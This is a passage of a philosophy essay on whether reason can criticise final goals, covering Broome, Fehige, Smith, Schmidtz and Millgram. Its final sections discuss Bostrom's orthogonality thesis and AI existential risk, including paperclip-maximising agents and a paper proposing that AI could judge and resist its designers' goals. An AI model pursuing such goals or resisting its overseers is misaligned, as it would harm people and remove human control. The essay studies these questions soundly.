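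Maurice's preferences are circular, like those of the woman with the prints, but his explanation makes sense. The natural response is that we have described his options too crudely. Staying at home when he could have gone to Rome is a different option from staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering. He prefers the first to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to the second. This ranks four options without a circle, so he doesn't violate transitivity.

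Unfortunately, everyone else can use the same trick. Suppose someone chooses between A, B and C in pairs. If we describe each option partly by the alternative it was offered with, there are six options, such as A-offered-with-B and B-offered-with-A, and each appears in only one pair. But choices between pairs can violate transitivity only if the same option appears in more than one pair. So if people may describe their options as finely as they like, no series of such choices can violate it. The woman with the prints could defend herself this way too.

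Broome sees two ways to prevent this. We could say that two outcomes are different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Or we could let people describe outcomes as finely as they like, but require them to be indifferent between two outcomes that don't differ in such a way. On either proposal, only some differences can justify a preference. Cowardice may be one of them, but the mere fact that C was also available presumably isn't.

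A Humean can't accept either proposal, since both say that certain preferences are irrational however well they fit with everything else a person wants. Broome concludes that a Humean has to give up either moderation or Humeanism.

If Broome is right, his argument applies to more than holidays. Someone who thinks that reason can determine which differences matter could add that the day of the week doesn't matter. Parfit's man would then have to be indifferent between agony on Tuesday and equal agony on Wednesday, so he couldn't rationally choose the worse pain because of its date. Broome's argument would show that a Humean who wants people's choices to be consistent needs some rule about which differences matter, so she can't reject the rule about Tuesdays just because it restricts what people may want. The argument doesn't prove that there is a rule about days of the week.

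### Can the moderate Humean escape?

According to Filipović, James Dreier replied to Broome in 1996 that Maurice also has preferences he could never act on. For instance, Maurice can ask whether he would prefer staying at home to mountaineering if staying at home weren't cowardly. He will never face this choice, because staying at home is cowardly whenever he can choose mountaineering, but he can imagine it. Under his redescribed preferences, he prefers home without cowardice to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, so transitivity requires him to prefer home without cowardice to mountaineering. If he doesn't, he is inconsistent after all.

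Filipović thinks this test is too easy to pass. He describes an investor called Herb, who prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. Herb hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer but likes it when the alternative is Renault. We can easily suppose that Herb also has all the imaginary preferences Dreier requires. He is then consistent, but his preferences look as circular as before.

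However, Filipović also says that Herb's only objective is a higher return on his investment. A Humean can therefore criticise Herb's choices for not serving his own end, because a share doesn't earn more when it appears next to a Renault share. If we change the story so that Herb cares about the pairings for their own sake, he has an odd final goal, like the clerk who wants to visit every railway station. A Humean should be able to accept that someone with such a goal can be consistent.

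This suggests that facts about a person's psychology can limit redescription, without a rule about which preferences are rational. The woman with the prints can defend herself only if she really cares what else the dealer was offering. If she cares only about which print hangs on her wall, then A is the same option to her each time, and her preferences are inconsistent.

Mamou's 2020 reply to Broome uses a similar idea. According to Filipović, Mamou holds that we can apply decision theory only after describing the options to include everything that matters to the agent, so she can't add details later to escape criticism. Filipović objects that this is still far too permissive, because someone with circular preferences can usually find something that matters to her when comparing one pair of options but not another.

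It does allow a great deal, but a Humean should expect that. The more serious problem is that we can no longer tell from someone's choices alone whether she is consistent. We also need to know what she cares about, and we need a way to find this out that doesn't rely on her choices. This is a difficulty for economists who define a preference as a disposition to choose, but not for Fehige, who thinks that what someone desires depends on what she would feel.

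A money pump argument wouldn't help Broome's side here. As Filipović points out, these arguments work only if we treat the options as goods that stay the same through every exchange. Suppose Maurice pays to swap his week at home for the mountains, then pays to swap the mountains for Rome, and is then offered a week at home in place of Rome for another payment. He has now had the chance to go climbing and given it up, so this week at home may seem worse to him than the one he started with. If it does, he probably won't pay for the last exchange.

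Broome's own solution has difficulties too. Filipović changes the story so that Maurice would spend his week at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing that after refusing to climb one. For Broome, whether feeling silly makes staying at home a different outcome depends on whether it makes the week any worse. It's hard to see how to decide that without first deciding whether Maurice may rationally mind feeling silly. Filipović would rather stop redescribing the options and accept that transitivity doesn't apply everywhere, so that Maurice violates it without doing anything wrong.

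### Fehige's argument for leaving ends alone

So far the Humean has mostly been answering objections. Fehige also has a positive argument, which starts from what it is for someone's life to go well:

1. Nothing is good for a person unless it has some connection with her mind. Sunshine does no good to someone who is indifferent to it and to everything that it brings.
2. Pleasure satisfies this condition, and so does getting what one wants.
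3. Pleasure can't be the whole of a person's good. If a dying writer struggles to finish a book because she wants people to read it, someone who throws away the typescript after her death has harmed her, though she feels nothing.
4. But pleasure is always among the things that people want. To want something is to be pleased at the full thought of it, and nobody can fully imagine a pleasant state without being in that state.
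5. So what is good for a person is getting what she wants.
6. It is rational for people to do what they believe is best for them.
7. So it is rational for people to do what they believe will best satisfy their desires.

Fehige doesn't mean that rational people are selfish. Someone who longs to help others gets what she wants when they do well.

The sixth step is the surprising one in a defence of a Humean view. Hume said that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer what one acknowledges to be one's lesser good, but Fehige calls a person who acts that way irrational. Fehige may well be right, but he then relies on a requirement of prudence that Hume rejected, and an opponent may ask why there can't be other requirements too.

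The fourth step is doubtful for a different reason. A woman waiting for a bus in the rain can imagine a hot bath in great detail and stay miserable. Fehige would say that she hasn't *fully* imagined it, but this makes full imagination a very demanding standard. If he were right, he could apply the same reasoning to pain. If Parfit's man fully imagined Tuesday's agony, he would feel something like it. The thought would then be horrible to him, and on Fehige's account he would want to avoid the pain. His mistake would be that he hadn't fully imagined what he was choosing. A Humean could then agree that he had gone wrong, but only by denying that anyone could have the preference that Parfit described.

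The argument is about how people should pursue their desires, and doesn't yet show that the desires themselves are beyond criticism. Fehige supports that further claim with a challenge. He accepts that people often ought to change what they want. A smoker should try to lose his taste for cigarettes, and a man in love with someone who will never love him back should try to get over her. But each of them will satisfy more of his desires if he changes. Fehige asks for a case where someone rationally ought to change a desire without the prospect of such a gain, and says he knows of none. He also thinks it would be presumptuous for a theory of rationality to count collecting stamps as rational but not collecting coins.

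Fehige's critics will offer Parfit's man as such a case. Fehige could answer that the man will want Tuesday's pain to stop once it starts, and that this future desire counts too. Fehige does count future desires, though he says he does so for simplicity and that the truth may be more complicated. This answer applies to a man whose preferences change at midnight, but not to one who still doesn't mind the pain when Tuesday comes.

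### Would fully rational people want the same things?

Michael Smith thinks reasoning can do much more to our desires than Fehige allows. Hills (2008) explains in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?* that Smith accepts most of Williams's account of deliberation but adds that we also deliberate by trying to fit our desires into a more coherent and unified whole. For example, a woman who is fond of several particular cats might come to see this as part of a general love of cats. If she has a desire that doesn't fit with any of her others, she'll be inclined to give it up.

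Parfit's man seems to have a desire of this kind. He generally cares about his own pain, but makes an exception that nothing else in his outlook explains. If he tried to make his desires more unified, that exception would be an obvious thing to drop.

Smith goes on to claim that all possible rational creatures "would desire alike" about what to do in any given circumstances. Part of the task of reasoning about our desires, he says, is to look for a set that other rational creatures would also arrive at if they were looking for the same thing. If he is right, then rational immunity is false, because anyone whose final goals differ from the ones that fully rational people would share still has some reasoning to do. (More recently, Smith (2025), in *The Ethics of Agency*, defends two moral principles that people must weigh against each other, one similar to a rule about how to treat others and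 the other to a demand for good consequences.)

Hills doubts that reason requires this kind of unity. Suppose someone likes greyhounds because they are strong, poodles because they are elegant, and chihuahuas because they fit in a purse. He might conclude that he loves dogs, but he needn't, and he may find that he can't stand Scottish terriers. Hills also denies that conflicting desires are like contradictory beliefs. A man with only five dollars may want to give five dollars to each of two charities. He can't do both, but he wouldn't be any more rational if he stopped caring about one of them.

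Smith compares unity among desires with unity among beliefs. We do think worse of a scientific theory that makes an unexplained exception for Tuesdays, but partly because we expect such a theory to be false. A desire isn't true or false, so a Humean will ask what is wrong with a desire that makes such an exception. Smith can't answer that the desire fails to match what is really valuable unless he assumes that some things are valuable whatever people want.

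Unity also doesn't determine how Parfit's man should remove his exception. He could start caring about pain on Tuesdays or stop caring about pain altogether. He would almost certainly choose the first, but that is because he already dreads pain on the other six days. The clerk who wants to visit every railway station could make his desires highly unified by giving up every other desire. Smith would say that other rational creatures wouldn't come to share his desire. But they may have started with different desires, and it takes a further argument to show that perfect reasoning would lead everyone to the same desires, whatever they started with.

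## How can anyone reason about final goals?

A nun wondering whether to leave her order at forty usually asks what she should live for, not what all rational creatures would want. She may spend years on the question, take advice and change her mind twice, and she seems to be reasoning about a final goal. An instrumentalist has to say either that she is really reasoning about means or that her thinking about ends isn't reasoning.

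Aristotle seems to side with the instrumentalist, because he wrote that we deliberate about means, not ends. Most scholars think he didn't quite mean this, but Cammack, in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends*, thinks he did. She adds, however, that Aristotle used "deliberation" only for thinking about practical matters within our power, so he could still allow people to reflect on their ends in other ways.

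### Weighing the means

The philosopher Aurel Kolnai contradicted Aristotle in the title of his paper "Deliberation Is of Ends". He held that finding out what causes what isn't yet practical reasoning, a point Williams borrowed from him. If Kolnai was right, even people choosing between means must be deliberating about something other than causes.

Suppose a woman wants to get her frail father to his grandson's wedding, two hundred miles away. The train is quick, but he would have to climb a flight of stairs when he changes. A taxi would use up the money for her summer holiday. Her brother would drive him for free, but she hasn't spoken to her brother for six years. She can find all this out in half an hour and still not know what to do, because she is unsure how much her father's comfort, her holiday and her pride matter.

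An instrumentalist can accept nearly all of this. The woman already cares about all three things and is working out which arrangement would serve them best overall. Nothing in her thinking shows that she is wrong to care about any of them. The example counts only against a crude version of instrumentalism, on which people pursue one goal at a time.

The case is harder to redescribe if she had no settled view of how much her pride mattered until she had to choose, because then she had no existing weights to consult. The instrumentalist has to say that reason can't guide her at this point and she simply picks an option. People who have made such choices often feel that they were thinking rather than choosing arbitrarily, but the feeling doesn't prove that they were.

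### Making a vague end precise

*Deliberation and Practical Reason* (Wiggins, 1980) points out that something can be "toward the end", in Aristotle's phrase, by being part or all of that end, as well as by causing it. Wiggins reads Aristotle as holding that finding out what an end consists in is partly an intellectual problem, and that a self-indulgent man's choices reveal his misconceptions about the end.

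Suppose a widower wants to be a good grandfather. He could pay the school fees, have the children every Wednesday, or teach the eldest to fish. These are different versions of being a good grandfather, rather than causes of it, and he has to decide which he means. He rejects the fees because he realises he wants to be someone the children will ring when they are in trouble. His goal has changed, since a month ago he would have counted paying the fees as a success.

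Instrumentalists can reply that parts of an end are means to it, and that the grandfather has merely found suitable parts. David Schmidtz, a critic of instrumentalism, makes a similar point against some of Aristotle's commentators. In his example, a man who is wondering if a maroon tie would look right need not be asking himself if he should put on a suit at all. But everyone knows what a suit is, while the grandfather has no such settled idea to match his options against, so the comparison doesn't refute his example.

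The more serious difficulty is saying what makes one version of an end better than another. If nothing does, the grandfather has changed his end without reasoning about it. Henry Richardson's doctoral dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), argues that people can rationally specify their ends and reconcile them with one another. For instance, the grandfather may also want his daughter not to feel that he is taking over, and that gives him a reason to prefer the fishing to the Wednesdays.

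Making an end precise can also reveal a conflict. Elijah Millgram argued in his dissertation, *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning* (1991), that when people learn what they really want, they may find that their desires are incompatible and that reason requires them to revise some. For example, a man might think he can be a good grandfather and retire to Spain, until he works out that being a good grandfather means being nearby.

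These are good reasons to prefer one version of an end to another, but they all come from other things the person wants. An instrumentalist can therefore treat specification as an extension of his view. Wiggins's reading of Aristotle would refute the instrumentalist, because on that reading a person can be mistaken about what living well consists in, however well his wants fit together. But this argument needs the further premise that there is a truth about living well.

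### Ends that people achieve by acquiring other ends

The grandfather at least had an end to start from, but a teenager may have no idea what she wants to do with her life. Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, describes Kate, who wanted to settle on a career. He calls an end like hers *maieutic*, from the Greek for midwifery, because a person achieves it by coming to have other ends. Kate achieved hers by deciding to become a surgeon, an end she now pursues for its own sake.

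Schmidtz argues that surgery can be a final goal for Kate even though she chose it in order to have a career, because her reasons for *choosing* an end can differ from her reasons for *pursuing* it. If she were a surgeon only for the prestige, she would have no reason to continue once she stopped caring about prestige. But she no longer pursues the end of settling on a career, because she has already achieved it, and her work as a surgeon still has a point. Schmidtz suggests that someone might similarly cultivate a love of writing because it will help him get a university job, and still want to write after he retires.

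His most persuasive example is Kate's marriage. Kate wants somebody to share her life with, and she chooses her husband partly for that reason. Then he dies in a car accident. If he had been only a means to having someone to live for, she could return to her original goal and look for another husband. She can't, because she had come to love him in particular.

Kate didn't come to love him, or surgery, by an act of will. According to Schmidtz, people often grow into their ends by habit. Someone with no decisive reason to prefer one career to another can sensibly pick one and hope to grow into it, much as someone who needs a car eventually has to stop comparing models and buy one.

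Some choices still turn out better than others. Schmidtz judges them by how much they give a person to live for, which depends partly on what else she cares about. Kate also plays jazz guitar for its own sake, but her friends find her playing intolerable. She wants to be good at what she does, so the guitar could never satisfy her as surgery does. Bob, who regards being high on drugs as good in itself, has a stronger reason to give it up. The drugs would make him worse at pursuing any goal and less inclined to care about one, and nobody could depend on him.

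Schmidtz also tries to show that no end has to remain unjustified. People begin with an instinct to survive, but their commitment to survival weakens if they have nothing to survive for, so they have a reason to find things to live for. Those things then give them a reason to survive, because they can't raise their children or finish their research if they are dead. Each end now supports another. He compares the original instinct to a launching pad, because people start from it and then leave it behind.

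The circle explains how a person's ends can come to support one another, but it doesn't favour any particular ends. The ends of a miser who lives for his gold support one another in the same way. Schmidtz says he has shown that final ends can be "rational as choices, not as ends per se". He relies only on ordinary reasoning about means, so he extends instrumentalism instead of refuting its account of how people reason. But he does refute the assumption that means-end reasoning can have no bearing on which final goals people have.

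His account also implies, though he doesn't dwell on it, that a person's reason for adopting a goal can stop being their reason for pursuing it. Suppose the retired clerk took up visiting railway stations because his doctor told him to get out more, and by the time he got fit he loved stations. His doctor can't now argue him out of it by pointing out that he is well, because he no longer visits them for his health.

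### Learning what matters

Kate hoped she would come to find surgery worthwhile. Millgram thinks people can *find out* whether something is worthwhile by trying it.

Millgram (1993), in *Pleasure in Practical Reasoning*, describes Michelle, who worked for a company that looked after plants in offices. One of her trees had lost nearly all its leaves. Replacing it would have been expensive, so she pruned it, watered it carefully and applied rooting hormone, and it recovered. She was thrilled, concluded that she liked the challenge of reviving living things, and decided that her next job would involve it. She had started work on the tree to save her employer money and ended up with a new goal that she pursued for its own sake.

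Millgram compares Michelle's pleasure to the conviction someone feels on opening the refrigerator and seeing milk. The person wants to know whether there is any milk, not to acquire a conviction, but the conviction is normally a good guide. According to Millgram, pleasure is likewise a fallible judgement that what one is experiencing is desirable. He calls generalising from such judgements practical induction. It resembles the ordinary induction by which we infer from many cold Januaries that January is cold.

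Displeasure can count against a goal in the same way. Pat was waitressing in New York while trying to become a dancer. She started each job with enthusiasm but soon hated it, fought with the boss and lost the job. Eventually she thought, "I'm crying all the time, so I must not be doing the right thing." She treated her misery as a sign that something was wrong and gave up waitressing.

Waitressing was only Pat's way of paying the rent, but the same could happen with a final goal. Suppose a man has always wanted to run a country pub for its own sake. He buys one, and within a year he dreads opening time. In an interview, *Practical Rationality and Division of Labor*, Millgram says that people can avoid some of these disappointments by first trying out parts of what they want. The man could, for example, have worked a few weekends in someone else's pub.

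Instrumentalists can redescribe such cases in several ways. One is to say that Michelle wanted pleasure all along and discovered that reviving trees was a means to it. Millgram replies that she wants to look after trees, not to get pleasure by looking after them. He adds that someone who sought pleasure without caring whether its objects were desirable would be like a man who sought out smooth salesmen because he enjoyed being convinced. Once he saw what he was doing, he would find it hard to be convinced. This is a good argument against hedonism, but an instrumentalist doesn't have to be a hedonist.

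Perhaps Michelle had some other general desire, such as one for challenges. Millgram thinks instrumentalists invent these desires too easily. If someone first wants a blender and ends up wanting a food processor, instrumentalists will say he really wanted an impressive kitchen appliance. If he then decides on expensive spices instead, they will have to say he wanted excitement in the kitchen. They tend to end up attributing to him a desire for happiness, which is too empty to reason from until he has worked out what his happiness would consist in.

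Millgram developed the view in *Practical Induction* (1997). Buckareff, in *Elijah Millgram, Practical Induction*, illustrates it with a man who has enjoyed many pints of Guinness and concludes that Guinness is worth drinking. A sceptic can explain this as an ordinary prediction that he'll enjoy the next pint, combined with a desire for a beer of that sort. Millgram accepts that some cases are like this, but argues that people who enter a new kind of activity often have no existing desire that matches what they learn there. Buckareff isn't sure this is enough, because some of the conclusions still look like predictions, which belong to theoretical reasoning.

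Instrumentalists have a better reply if they accept Fehige's account, on which to desire something is, roughly, to be disposed to be pleased by the full thought of it. Michelle may have had this disposition before she touched the tree, in which case the experience showed her something she already wanted. Similarly, the publican had never fully pictured running a pub, and he discovered that he didn't want to run one. On this account, we have to accept that people have a great many desires for things they have never thought about, but we don't have to invent a general desire for each occasion.

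Saying that the publican was wrong about the pub is closer than it looks to saying that he was wrong about himself, because Millgram agrees that different things are desirable for different people. The difference matters when a man knows exactly what running a pub is like and loves every hour of it. Millgram thinks pleasure can mislead, so he can say that the pub might still not be worth wanting. An instrumentalist can't say this unless the pub damages something else the man cares about.

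Millgram mentions drug addicts as people whose pleasure misleads them. An instrumentalist can explain their mistake too, because addicts usually have other wants that the drug frustrates. If pleasure is evidence of something beyond what a person wants, practical induction refutes instrumentalism. The cases of Michelle and Pat don't show that pleasure is such evidence, since an instrumentalist can also explain what they learnt.

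In the interview, Millgram instead argues that instrumentalism works for a migrating bird, which can acquire a desire to fly south when winter approaches. People, by contrast, move between occupations that didn't exist when their ancestors were evolving, so they couldn't have been born with the right goals for them. This makes it very plausible that people need *some* way for experience to change their goals. But that process needn't be a kind of inference, since hunger and boredom also change goals usefully.

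### Ways to lose a final goal

These examples and some of the earlier ones suggest five ways a person can lose a final goal or have it altered.

| What happens | Example | What an instrumentalist can say | What else the person needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A belief behind the goal proves false | A man learns that his great-aunt invented the ancestor he wanted to honour | He has corrected a mistaken belief | Beliefs that respond to evidence |
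| The goal loses to another goal | Bob gives up drugs because he wants people to be able to rely on him | He has served his goals better overall | A competing goal |
| The person refines the goal | The grandfather decides against paying the fees | He has made his ends fit together, but no version is more rational in itself | Something that favours one version |
| Experience discredits the goal | The publican dreads opening time | He has learnt about himself, or his wants have changed, but he has no evidence against the goal itself | Feelings that don't just register success at the goal |
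| A cause that is no reason removes the goal | A man stops caring about chess after a head injury | He is neither more nor less rational for the change | Nothing |

Instrumentalists can accept that all of these things happen. But they must deny both that the grandfather's new goal is more rational because of what it aims at and that the publican's misery is evidence that a goal he really had wasn't worth having.

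Habit is difficult to place in the table. A man who goes to the casino with his colleagues every Friday may grow to love gambling much as Kate grew to love surgery. Neither inferred anything while it was happening. But Kate had a reason to start a process she expected to change her, while the gambler just went along. We can therefore assess her decision to begin, though the habit itself acted on both of them as a cause.

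### What could someone with only one goal do?

Except for those with brute causes, every change in the table depends on something in the person other than the goal being changed. Schmidtz quotes the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who thought that people can't ask how they should live unless they already care about some things. Schmidtz agrees that they need a fairly stable starting point, but adds that they may later leave it behind.

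We can see why by imagining a clerk who wants to visit every railway station in Britain and wants nothing else, not even comfort. When he asks whether to give up, he can consider only how many stations he would visit if he did, and that is nearly always fewer than if he carried on.

He could still lose the goal if it rested on a belief that turned out to be false, perhaps that his late father had asked him to finish the list. If it rests on no belief, new information will only change his route. No other goal competes with it. He may need to decide whether a station counts if he stays on the train, but if both rules would serve him equally well, he can only pick one arbitrarily. If his only pleasure comes from reaching new stations, visiting them will never disappoint him.

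Schmidtz's account gives the clerk one way to acquire a second final goal. He might work out that a man who loved walking would stay fit for longer and reach more stations. So he takes up walking in the hope of growing to love it, and he does. Now he has two final goals, and he may one day choose to miss his train so that he can walk. But he must already tend to become attached to what he practises, and that tendency is something besides his original goal. He must also expect to reach more stations by loving walking than by walking only for the sake of the stations. If he could walk just as far without loving it, he would have no reason to want to love it.

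That something else needn't be a desire. Michael Smith would say that the clerk's ability to reason is enough to lead him towards the desires that all rational creatures would share. An instrumentalist would reply that the clerk can reason as well as anyone and will use that ability to plan his connections.

Real people rarely have only one goal, but they can move in that direction. Schmidtz describes a chess grandmaster who thinks nothing matters as much as chess, partly because he is losing his capacity to care about other things. Other people can see that he might have had more to live for, but he is less and less able to see it himself. If he ever gets tired of chess, he will have nothing else to care about.

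## Why do AI theorists say that any intelligence can go with any goal?

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, imagines artificial intelligences whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate digits of pi forever, or make as many paperclips as possible. They resemble the clerk who wants only to visit railway stations, but they could be far more intelligent than any human. Bostrom thinks that becoming more intelligent wouldn't necessarily improve their goals.

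Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The name comes from geometry, where orthogonal lines meet at right angles. On a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, Bostrom thinks there is a possible agent at almost every point. He says "more or less" because there are some exceptions. A very simple mind might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

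### What the thesis takes from Hume

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong, who worked with Bostrom at Oxford, compares the thesis to Hume's separation of reason from morality. Bostrom compares it only to the Humean theory of motivation, which says that belief alone never moves anyone to act. He doesn't appeal to the Humean theory of reasons or to instrumentalism.

The Humean theory of motivation helps answer an objection to the claim that any intelligence can go with any goal. A sufficiently intelligent agent might come to believe that suffering is bad, and perhaps anyone who believes this must want to prevent suffering. Sufficient intelligence would then bring at least one goal with it. If Hume is right, however, the agent could have the belief without the desire.

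Many philosophers reject this theory, so Bostrom describes three ways the orthogonality thesis could be true without it. One is that an agent could have standing desires strong enough to override any motive its beliefs gave it. Suppose that believing killing is wrong always gives the believer some motive not to kill. A machine might want paperclips so much that this motive never changed what it did. Unlike the clerk, though, this machine would have a motive to weigh against its goal.

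An agent might also be extremely intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that motivate. This is easy to imagine if the agent only designs bridges. It's harder to imagine if the agent has to outmanoeuvre people, because it would need to predict what they'll do, and people often act on their moral views. Still, a historian can predict how an inquisitor will treat a heretic without thinking that heresy is wrong. The agent would need to know what people *think* is right, and this knowledge might not motivate it at all.

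Finally, a system might be so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire. Bostrom suggests calling it an "optimization process". It isn't obvious in what sense such a system would have a final goal, but Armstrong's informal test is whether an agent reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. By this test, if a system ends up making ice cream wherever we start it, making ice cream is among its goals.

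### Is the thesis true by definition?

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it to mean more. He therefore doesn't have to decide whether Parfit's man who doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays is irrational, as long as the man could be an excellent planner.

Bostrom's definition of intelligence looks like Russell's definition of "reason" as the choice of the right means. Bostrom's thesis that intelligence can serve any end is still a substantive claim rather than a trivial result of this definition, because a definition can leave out something that always comes with the thing defined. We can define a good marathon runner without mentioning body weight, yet nobody who weighs thirty stone is one. Similarly, Bostrom's definition leaves open the possibility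 that any mind that becomes very good at planning also becomes curious or kind.

The definition does exclude one kind of objection. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that the ability to work out which goals are worth pursuing could count as a form of intelligence. An agent with this ability could judge the goals people gave it, and perhaps resist them. The paper argues that treating intelligence as purely instrumental is a value-laden choice, because it encourages developers to build systems that can't question their designers' goals.

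That is a good point about what people should build, but changing the definition of intelligence wouldn't make a machine with a bad goal any less capable. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, considers a machine that could build Dyson spheres, vast structures around stars that collect their energy. He points out that the machine would be just as powerful whether or not we called it intelligent.

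Someone who thinks the paperclip goal is contrary to reason can therefore accept the orthogonality thesis, provided she grants that a machine could plan brilliantly without the part of reason that assesses final goals. Because the thesis is compatible with her view, it gives no support to instrumentalism. Building a superb planner that cared only about paperclips would show that such a machine is possible, but not whether it was making a mistake.

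### Possible, undamaged, likely

People use "orthogonality" for at least three claims, and the evidence for one often isn't evidence for another:

- The weak form: an extremely intelligent agent with a strange or immoral final goal is possible.
- The strong form: such an agent needs no defect or special complication to keep it from seeing that its goal is pointless.
- The tendency claim: the methods people really use to train AI tend to produce such agents, or at least don't steer them away from bad goals.

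Yudkowsky explains the strong form by imagining aliens who pay us a fortune for every paperclip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. We would do some science, build factories and keep ourselves fed. He thinks an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could reason at least as well as we would, because it would face the same questions about what leads to more paperclips. If such an agent could be intelligent only by failing to notice how silly paperclips are, the strong form would be false, but the weak form might still be true.

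(James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Olle Häggström use "weak" and "strong" differently. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), the weak version is that each pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in *some* environment, and the strong version is that it is possible in *any* environment.)

The tendency claim doesn't follow from either form. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, and doesn't imply that we could easily give a superintelligent agent whatever goal we like. *A tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the name encourages confusion because many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". The *AGI Safety Literature Review* moves quickly from the claim that any intelligence is compatible with any goal to the warning that beneficial goals "will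 not emerge automatically" as a system gets smarter. The warning follows if it means only that nothing guarantees good goals, but it needs other evidence if it means that good goals won't in fact emerge.

*The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* quotes an objection from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that is affected by the same ambiguity. Aaronson says that anyone who accepts the "practical version" of the thesis can't regard education and enlightenment as ways to make people morally better. This is a problem for someone who thinks that learning never improves anyone's goals, but not for the weak form of the thesis, which is compatible with education improving nearly every human who receives it.

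Even the weak form has some practical importance. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes the thesis to mean that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee that it will care about human welfare or dislike power. Developers therefore shouldn't be extremely confident about a system's goals just because it is intelligent.

### Can we describe how to build one?

Armstrong tries to show that such agents are possible by describing how they could come to exist. He first excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complicated that they would cripple the agent, such as one that takes twenty years to check.

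Armstrong begins with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that learns to collect as much reward as possible. It would do this extremely well for any reward signal we gave it, but nobody could build it, because no computer could carry out its calculations. Armstrong therefore imagines an agent that has AIXI's impossible resources and some goal G, and that tries to design a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue G. If the agent could succeed, such a machine is possible, even though the agent itself is not.

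Anyone who denies the thesis has to say that, for some goal G, this designer would fail, a human society would fail after trying for a million years, and no course of evolution or training could ever produce an efficient agent with that goal. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong. But someone who thinks that a deep understanding of the world brings concern for others can already explain why every attempt would fail. AIXI shows that at least one precisely defined agent could combine great intelligence with almost any measurable goal. This doesn't refute her directly, because AIXI's reward is an input it can't revise, but she has to explain why the combination becomes impossible once computing power is limited.

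Armstrong thinks that if we could build machines about as intelligent as people, we could give them any goal that some person has had, including the goals of saints, serial killers, conceptual artists and instinctive accountants. He extends this range by considering threats. Someone with a gun to his head will put his whole mind into filing papers or walking dogs, and the gun doesn't change how intelligent he is. Similarly, if one part of a program threatened another, the whole program would work towards whatever the threatening part measured, and by Armstrong's test that would be the program's goal. Someone with a stricter idea of goals could say that the threatened part's only goal is survival.

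His best argument concerns an oracle, a superintelligent system that does nothing but answer questions accurately. Suppose someone connects an oracle to a machine of ordinary intelligence that has goal G. The machine asks which of its possible actions would best achieve G, then does what the oracle recommends. Together they form a superintelligent agent with goal G. Anyone who thinks that understanding would have changed the goal must either explain how the oracle's understanding could change the other machine's goal or say that oracles are impossible. But any intelligent agent must be able to predict the consequences of actions, and it would be odd if this ability worked only for certain goals.

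Armstrong distinguishes two ways he could be wrong. Every superintelligence that humans could build might end up with one of a small set of goals, or there might only be some large categories of goals that none could have. He thinks the first is very unlikely, because designers who expected it would do all they could to prevent it, but he admits that his argument works less well against the second. He says the main lesson for AI designers is that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. He also says the first real systems will come from particular teams aiming at a narrow range of goals.

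### Must a good argument move every mind?

Yudkowsky argues in *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, that for any argument there is a possible mind it wouldn't convince. He is replying to people who expect that a superintelligence would eventually find an argument showing that paperclips don't matter.

He first appeals to the number of possible minds. There are about two to the power of a trillion minds that we could describe in a trillion bits or less, so a claim about all of them has that many chances to be false. This isn't very persuasive by itself, because a claim can be true of infinitely many things, as the claim that all triangles have three sides is.

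Yudkowsky's physical argument is better. Suppose a transistor in some mind puts out +3 volts when the mind accepts an argument. We could build an almost identical mind with a small mechanism, which Yudkowsky pictures as a little grey man under a trapdoor, that switches the output to −3 volts at that moment. No law of physics prevents this. He concludes that compulsion is a property of the minds that process arguments rather than of the arguments themselves. He thinks people resist this conclusion because they imagine a reasonable ghost inside the machine that could read the program and decide to ignore it, when the program is the AI itself.

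Yudkowsky also applies the point to ordinary reasoning about evidence. Suppose two minds see someone draw four red balls and one white ball from a barrel. One uses Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the number of red balls and two to the total number of draws. It therefore gives the next ball a (4 + 1)/(5 + 2) = 5/7 chance of being red. The other mind began with different assumptions about the barrel and gives it a 2/7 chance. Both have followed the rules of probability correctly from their starting assumptions.

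*No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* points out that the essay doesn't refute the idea of objective moral truth, though some readers have thought it does, because the same reasoning applies to everything. An argument can be good without persuading every possible mind. Some possible minds reject the most basic rules of logic, like Lewis Carroll's Tortoise, and others expect the future to be unlike the past. No argument would convince them that the Earth is billions of years old, but that doesn't make its age a matter of opinion.

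A commenter on that post distinguishes minds in general from minds that are sufficiently sane or intelligent. All the minds that are good at drawing true conclusions might accept relativity. It would be more interesting if some of them could still be indifferent to human life. The orthogonality thesis depends on this claim, and the grey man doesn't establish it. If he reversed a mind's conclusions about arithmetic, it would soon be bad at building bridges. Yudkowsky has to show that reversing a mind's response to *moral* arguments needn't make it worse at anything else. He answers that a paperclip agent can plan entirely by asking factual questions, such as how many paperclips an action would produce, without ever needing to ask whether paperclips are worth making.

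### Does the case for AI risk use two kinds of intelligence?

A machine that can outwit the human race could surely think about what it is doing. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, build an objection on this. They set out the standard argument that AI could destroy humanity as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
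2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

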